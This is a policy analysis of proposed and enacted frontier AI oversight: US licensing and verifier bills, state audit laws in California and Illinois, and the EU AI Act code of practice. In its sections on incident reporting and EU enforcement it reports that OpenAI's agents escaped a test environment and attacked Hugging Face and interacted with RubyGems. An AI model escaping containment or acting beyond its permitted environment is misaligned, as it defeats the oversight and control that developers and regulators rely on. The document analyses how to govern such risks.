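The same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is more detailed than the framework, in September 2025. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over the information it requested. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill demands less than the framework in one respect, because a developer would only have to take part in the tests and could still deploy a model that did badly in them. The department would use the results to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that the bipartisan proposals for mandatory federal rules have yet to become law. Any that Congress has not passed by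 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, describes a much fuller system with three kinds of licence.

- A developer needs a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the senators' threshold and the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The application must include plans for reducing risk and for shutting the system down.
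- A cloud provider or data centre needs a compute licence if it can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. It must track its hardware and know who its customers are.
- A business that builds a product on a licensed model needs an application licence. The regulator grants it automatically if the product is much like one it has already licensed.

The threshold for data centres is low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, and a data centre of that size would have to run for more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Many universities and ordinary companies would therefore need a licence, although they could not train a frontier model on their own. The low threshold does make it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by spreading a training run over many small sites.

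ControlAI would give these powers to an independent commission, similar to the SEC, with members from both parties. An expert board could order the shutdown of a model. Some capabilities would be illegal in a model of any size, including escaping from a test environment and improving other AI systems. Amodei and other developers report that their models already help to build the next ones, so an agency that literally enforced the ban on improving other AI systems would stop much of the industry's current research.

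The White House officials' public rejection of "an FDA for AI" applies to this scheme, since ControlAI would fund its regulator through industry fees and cites the FDA as a proven example. Their objection is partly sound, because the FDA approves a fixed substance for a stated use, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses and its developer keeps changing it. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update models almost weekly. An agency that had to approve every version would either fall behind or stop looking closely.

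Ball's solution is to regulate the company instead of the model, so that oversight covers its research practices and all its models, including those it uses only internally. A licence could also apply to the company. The regulator would approve its security, testing procedures and managers, inspect them regularly, and require separate permission only for a step that greatly increased the danger. Such a licence would constrain the developer more than any audit scheme, because the developer would have to satisfy the regulator before acting, and missing or unclear evidence would delay the project.

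### From national licences to an international system

ControlAI has also written a version of its brief for use in any country. If a developer broke the bans in that version, a regulator could delete its systems and prosecute it. Ten countries that adopted the scheme would share the same thresholds, but a developer working in all ten would need ten licences.

Mutual recognition would reduce this duplication. American and European medicines regulators already accept each other's inspections of drug factories, while each decides for itself which drugs may go on sale. Similarly, the country where an AI developer is based could inspect its training facilities and test its models, and other countries could accept the findings but keep the right to refuse a model. This requires less trust between governments than accepting a foreign licence outright, and fewer people would need access to an unreleased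 model.

A treaty could go further and require each member to license the frontier developers on its territory, as the law of the sea requires states to supervise the seabed miners they sponsor. The treaty would need to set a minimum standard for those licences, because otherwise a developer could move to the most lenient member, as shipowners register vessels in countries with light rules. Members would also need a way to challenge a licence that another member had granted too easily. Such a treaty would be hard to negotiate while the United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposes licensing them.

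### Licensing the verifier

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident. It would license private regulators that showed they could achieve that result, and require each AI company to buy the services of one of them. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Instead of writing detailed technical rules, officials would have to measure whether each private regulator was achieving the required result.

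The government can measure a private regulator's results more easily for frequent harms than for rare ones. If the regulator oversees models that give dangerous medical advice, the government can count the errors. If it oversees models that might help someone make a biological weapon, even many years without an attack are weak evidence that the regulator is effective. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which requires some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

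Ball also proposes competing private bodies, but developers could choose whether to join. A developer that opts in would have to show a private body that it meets a heightened standard of care. In exchange, it would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or damage) when a customer misuses its model. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball adds that private bodies could pass safety information between developers, with less antitrust risk than if developers shared it directly.

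Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. Suppose oversight costs a developer $20 million a year, and the developer expects a 1% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit over misuse. Protection from such lawsuits is then worth about $10 million a year, so the developer stays out. At a 3% chance, it is worth $30 million and the developer joins. A voluntary scheme therefore works best where courts are likely to hold developers liable, and it is still uncertain how often they would. The protection would also prevent victims of misuse from recovering damages from the developer, often the only defendant with enough money to pay.

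Private verifiers may work across borders more easily than public agencies. An audit firm can open offices in several countries, obtain a licence in each and use one assessment for all of them, whereas an agency has no authority outside its country. But each government would decide which firms it trusted, and few would let a foreign firm see test results that bear on national security. The advantage is greatest for ordinary checks on governance and security procedures, and smallest for tests of the dangerous capabilities that most need international attention.

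### What California and Illinois enacted

California came close to adopting Ball's bargain. The state's SB 813 originated with Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The bill changed substantially between drafts, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

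The legislature removed that presumption. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 9 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, so a jury may still find a developer careless after hearing that it passed an audit.

SB 813 now mainly gives the state a way to recognise good auditors. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating an AI auditor as an independent verification organisation, and procedures for suspending it. The criteria must consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. A verifier may charge that company market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. No developer has to hire a verifier. Where practicable, the agency must also accept audits that a company has already commissioned under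 similar rules elsewhere.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it a first-in-the-nation framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had already described a Virginia law on independent verifiers in June, though that law also imposes no requirements on verifiers.

A companion law regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it for prosecution. The independence rules became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing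 it, but the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore hope for a well-paid job at the company as soon as the work was finished.

Illinois became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the annual audits begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

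The rest of the law follows a template shared with California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

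The Illinois audit checks whether a developer followed the rules, but the developer writes an important part of those rules in its own framework. The Accord's external auditor has the same weakness. However, Illinois attaches penalties to the duty and, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), sets requirements for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. A developer that hires an auditor to meet the Accord may well keep the same firm for Illinois, a year before anyone has to register in California.

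### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The main federal proposal on verifiers is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would place more duties on larger developers. All frontier developers would have to publish a report when they release a new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

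Under the bill, a developer counts as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. It must also file a statement identifying its owners and pay a fee before it may develop or operate a frontier model. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the bill gives officials no power to refuse a complete statement on safety grounds.

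The bill adds a licensed verifier for "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. The verifier assesses whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which goes beyond the compliance checks in Illinois and the Accord. It reports at least every six months and sends each report to the company and a Commerce Department official at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate the findings before the government sees them. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether the fixes are good enough. The company must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security.

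The definition of "adequate" may cause trouble because it requires a verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that its model will speed up medical research enough to justify a small chance of disaster. The verifier would have little evidence for estimating either the benefit or the risk, and some of the people put at risk might not benefit.

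A verifier's advice is also not automatically binding. The bill fines a company up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file its reports, but not for rejecting a recommended correction. Regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Otherwise, a company that openly declined to fix a problem would face bad publicity and perhaps an emergency order.

Those orders are the bill's strongest power. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days and is renewable. The developer can demand a hearing, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and courts generally cannot review it until it is final. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, and wilful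 defiance could bring up to ten years in prison. This arrangement avoids much of the constitutional difficulty of letting an industry body block releases itself, because the verifier only reports the risk and a public official decides whether to act.

The power applies only to an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. Read literally, these definitions cover a present risk even if the disaster itself is not close. A developer would surely argue for a narrower reading in court. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for the executive, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised demands, but officials could still try to act on other grounds.

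A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which the bill's sponsors had in mind, began in a structured test with an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and treats any loss of control of a model as a critical incident, so it is a better response to that attack.

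| Measure | Who must act | What it requires | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Criteria for designating verifiers, whom no developer has to hire | By 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration and independence rules | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Annual independent audit | 1 January 2028 |
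| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developers | Annual audit of compliance with their own framework | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very large frontier developers | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months | One year after a verifier with capacity is licensed |

A dispute over state law may decide whether the bill passes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a June draft that would have restricted state rules for three years. The July bill would stop states, with no time limit, from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. As introduced, it would put the Illinois audits in doubt. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive.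 Nobody had released the new text by the end of the month.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still before House committees. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped to pass his summer AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill and has said he would reject a federal standard that states may not exceed.

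### Captured agencies and lenient verifiers

A licensing agency funded by industry fees, as ControlAI proposes, would be especially vulnerable to capture by the industry. It could also be captured politically, because the president would nominate the commissioners and choose the chair. Fear of blame could push the agency the other way, toward being too strict, because officials are blamed far more for a model that causes a disaster than for delaying a useful one by a year. The public would at least know which agency was responsible for either mistake.

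Competing verifiers mainly face pressure to be lenient, because the developer chooses and pays them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008. The SEC officially recognised them and regulations made many investors rely on their ratings, but this did not make the ratings reliable. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

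Letting developers choose their verifier weakens oversight even if every verifier is honest. Suppose three verifiers each have an independent 80% chance of finding a certain flaw. If the developer must use one picked at random, the flaw goes undetected 20% of the time. If the developer can get informal opinions from all three and then hire the most favourable, the flaw goes undetected whenever at least one verifier misses it, or 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The FRONTIER Act prevents a company from hiding a report once it has hired a verifier, but not from seeking informal opinions from several beforehand. It also sets no minimum contract term, so the company can change verifiers after a bad report.

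Supporters of licensed verifiers can answer that the government may revoke a verifier's licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to correct it. A verifier that wants to stay in business should therefore report what it finds. The threat of revocation is weaker if only two or three verifiers are qualified, because revoking one licence could leave a developer with nobody to assess it, and an official might prefer a poor verifier to none.

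Revocation matters more because the bill largely protects verifiers from lawsuits. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few firms might agree to assess a system that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But a verifier that was merely careless would owe its victims nothing. Ball's proposal offered legal protection to developers, whereas the federal version gives it only to verifiers.

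Random assignment deals with the conflict more directly, and there is good evidence that it helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

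The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A measurement of chimney smoke is also much easier to check than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer. Still, the experiment suggests that the usual arrangement works poorly even when auditors are licensed. Neither the enacted state laws nor the FRONTIER Act requires random assignment or pooled fees. Reform may be politically difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the system.

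Pooled fees would be fairly simple to add, because the FRONTIER Act already has the Commerce Department collect registration fees from large developers. The department could collect the cost of verification the same way and pay the verifiers itself. Verifiers would need this protection because, like the planned Standards Authority, they would have too few paying companies to risk losing one. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report annually on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

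### Compliance costs and barriers to entry

Fixed compliance costs burden small developers more than large ones. The hypothetical figures below show the difference if full compliance costs every developer $20 million a year.

| Hypothetical | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Annual AI spending | $15 billion | $400 million |
| Fixed compliance cost | $20 million | $20 million |
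| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Cost as a share of AI spending | 0.13% | 5% |

The burden on the small developer is 200 times as heavy relative to revenue, but only about 38 times as heavy relative to AI spending. Its investors might tolerate an expense equal to 5% of AI spending. Developers that oppose regulation will tend to quote the revenue figure, but AI spending is arguably the better measure for a young company, which raises money to build models long before it sells much.

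A revenue threshold fixes most of this. In Illinois the small developer would not need an audit, because it earns less than $500 million a year. A company that had just crossed the threshold would owe the full $20 million, or 4% of its revenue, but few companies would turn away customers to avoid that. Under the FRONTIER Act, if these figures stayed the same for three years, the small developer would count as large but not very large, so it would need the annual audit but no licensed verifier. If the audit and related paperwork cost $3 million, its compliance costs would fall from 20% of revenue to 3%. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, similarly says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the tiers spare start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape".

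The bill applies its heavier duties only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company could spend $15 billion on AI and use its best models only for its own research. If its revenue stayed below $50 million over three years, it would not have to undergo any audit, even though a model it never released could still escape its control. Congress could close this gap by applying the duties to any developer with very high spending, regardless of revenue.

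Computing thresholds are closer to what a model can do, but they go out of date. Ball puts improvements in the efficiency of AI algorithms at around 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2 × 10²⁵ next year, far below the bill's threshold, so the bill could miss a dangerous new model. He also warns that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more and more small firms whose models are no longer near the frontier.

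The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects small firms but does nothing about dangerous models that need less computing power. A regulator could use computing power to decide which developers must run a basic set of tests, then use the results to decide which of them need a licensed verifier. A small company with a harmless model would pay for little beyond the tests.

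The public side of the system also needs funding. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Auditors' registration fees would help cover this, and auditors would presumably pass the fees on to their clients. If only a few audit firms qualify, the largest developers could also book most of the auditors' time. A smaller competitor that had crossed a threshold might then wait months for an assessment, even if it could afford one.

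## The EU code of practice: rules drafted with companies and enforced by a regulator

A European Union law common to 27 countries already binds American, Chinese and European frontier developers that supply models there, while federal licensing and auditing of these developers are still proposals in the United States. The law sets the duties, a code of practice written with the companies' help explains how to fulfil them, and a public regulator decides whether a company has done enough. This division of labour is called co-regulation.

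### From the AI Act to the developer

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the regulator can contact.

According to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, every provider must write technical documentation, tell businesses that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

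Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties apply even to models published under an open licence.

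The Act gives little detail on which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable, so the code of practice supplies the method. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the code an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance. Companies that sign it must still obey the Act. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the other rules, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

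The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

### How the code was drafted

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in September 2024. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the early paper on licensing. The experts chaired four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports more than 1,000 contributors, including developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups.

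The chairs published three drafts and took comments on each. They held separate workshops with the model providers, who would have to carry out the measures. The companies influenced the text but did not vote on it. The chairs delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains how to respect the wishes of copyright holders when collecting training data. Any provider can use both. The safety and security chapter is far longer and applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

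### From risk assessment to incident report

Under the safety and security chapter, a company first writes a framework describing how it will assess and limit systemic risk, and gives the AI Office a copy. It must then examine each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks that the model might create.

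The company tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Independent outside evaluators must also test it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become important because few people are qualified to test frontier models.

The company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, usually by defining levels of capability that would require stronger safeguards. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it before going ahead, which may mean delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model. The White House Accord has no such condition. However, the company sets the levels itself, so how strict the condition is depends on the AI Office.

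Around the time of release, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model, with the test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by its own employees.

The code sets deadlines for a company's first report of an incident to the AI Office, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

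| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A further report follows every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that.

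Incident reporting has already failed at least once. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI never filed the report the Act required. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A regulator that depends on companies to report their own accidents needs another way to find out about them, and the AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers that may help.

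### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission now lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. None of the best-known Chinese developers is on the list.

The Commission offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Google hoped the code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but worried that the rules could slow releases, depart from existing copyright law and expose trade secrets. Mistral signed a few weeks after it and other European companies asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act.

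xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code and is still not listed as a signatory. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

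A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties as one that signs. In its guidelines, the European Commission says it expects a company that hasn't signed to explain its own methods, for instance by comparing them point by point with the code, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission says it will focus on whether they follow the code. The Act also lets the Commission consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. These advantages of signing are useful but modest, and a company with Meta's legal staff can do without them.

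### Inspection, recall and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce its risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the fixed sum is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle owe €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although fines must be proportionate. A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

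A regulation in force since 10 August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out how inspections work. The Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, including at every level available to the company's own employees. It can require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are doing, which makes it harder for the company to prepare for their tests.

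The Commission may also appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It considers any contract they have had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. The company can object to an expert but doesn't choose one, which avoids the main conflict of interest in the Accord and the American audit laws.

In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law. In other cases, the provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and may see the evidence against it. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct.

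### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers in late August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. Separately, it asked companies that had not published training-data summaries to produce them and explain how they respect copyright. More than 30 companies received requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab48 reports that some are Chinese. The EU's rules have therefore begun to affect developers that no American accord covers, though a request for information is a small burden.

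Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. But *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU practice, a company can usually decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. However, the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider that fails to comply with a request, so ignoring one would be risky whatever its title.

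In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the office found them insufficient. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not announced a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

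### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament say the law leaves Europeans "unprotected" from such experiments, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. They want to fill the gap with new rules, including the AI liability rules that the EU shelved.

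The Commission disagrees, but has given two different accounts of its position. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the first large training run. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. Only the first account would let the AI Office correct a company's unsafe methods before an accident happened.

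The two accounts are partly compatible. A company that later sells a model in Europe may have to show that it managed the risks from the start of training. A model a company keeps for its own research would then remain outside the law until it escaped. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation, which focuses on when a product goes on sale. Frontier developers increasingly use their best models internally first, so this gap is likely to grow.

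The timing may also help OpenAI, since the attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission could fine anyone. The duties were already in force, but OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot apply its new penalties to earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor risk management continued after 2 August. Bloomberg's sources suggest that it may do this by treating the escapes as evidence of inadequate risk assessment.

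### A small office with distant companies to supervise

The New Indian Express puts the AI Office's staff at around 125. An earlier report by Pisonero Hernández gave a total of 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who may alert it to systemic risks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU's expanded capacity to evaluate models should be ready by 2027. Until then, the office has too few people to make full use of its rights to inspect models.

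The developer's own government can also hinder EU oversight. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it could test Anthropic's model Mythos, whose distribution abroad the US government had restricted. An EU official conceded that this could happen again. The Commission's strongest threat is to exclude a model from the European market, which gives it little leverage if the US government has already kept the model out.

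Politics may also discourage enforcement. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal investigations to raise tensions. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also handles the EU's trade relations with the United States. Benifei wants the office to have more independence, and this overlap is a good reason to grant it.

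### Who influenced the code

In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model providers had been given privileged access to the drafting and had used it to weaken the code. The providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while the hundreds of other participants had far fewer chances to discuss the text.

Some changes between drafts fit the complaint. Early versions required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft made this assessment optional. The workshops did not necessarily cause the change, since the chairs may have decided for themselves that the risk fitted poorly with the others. The final code also kept demands that many companies disliked, including outside evaluation, and Meta thought it went too far.

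The Commission can reply that independent experts wrote the code, and that the Commission and a board of member-state representatives, not the companies, judged it adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written binding rules of its own. The Act remains the law, and a public authority enforces it.

That reply answers the charge that companies control the system, but it only partly answers the charge that they influence it. The Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on the code, so the AI Office is less likely to look for a risk that the drafters left out. Signatories also have regular contact with the regulator through a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. This contact helps settle technical questions, and publishing the minutes would let others see what the companies ask for.

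Four of the 13 experts who led the drafting (Bengio, Anderljung, Matthias Samwald and Céline Castets-Renard) now sit on the scientific panel that advises the enforcer. They know the code's aims better than almost anyone, but may be slower than outsiders to notice its faults. The risk is small because the panel has 60 members.

### Small developers and delayed releases

The rules spare small developers mainly through the computing threshold. A company that trains a model below the threshold must complete some paperwork and have a copyright policy, but it doesn't have to test for dangerous capabilities or report incidents. Several small European firms, such as Pleias and LINAGORA, have signed the code, so at least some small developers can evidently manage the basic duties.

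Ball's warning that a fixed threshold comes to cover small firms as computing gets cheaper applies here too. Suppose a developer rents chips like Nvidia's H100 at $2.50 an hour and achieves 40% of their theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $17 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that and would have to run the same kinds of tests and file the same kinds of reports as Google. The Commission can raise the threshold, and the code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways, but there are no published figures yet on what complying with the safety chapter costs.

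Critics also say that strict rules delay new products in Europe, and some products have arrived late. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about four months after its release in the United States and Britain in 2023. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, and Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones. But all three cases began before the duties on general-purpose models took effect, and they mostly concerned data protection or, in Apple's case, the EU's competition rules for large platforms. They show that European regulation can slow a release, but not that the code does. The American export restrictions caused the long wait for Mythos.

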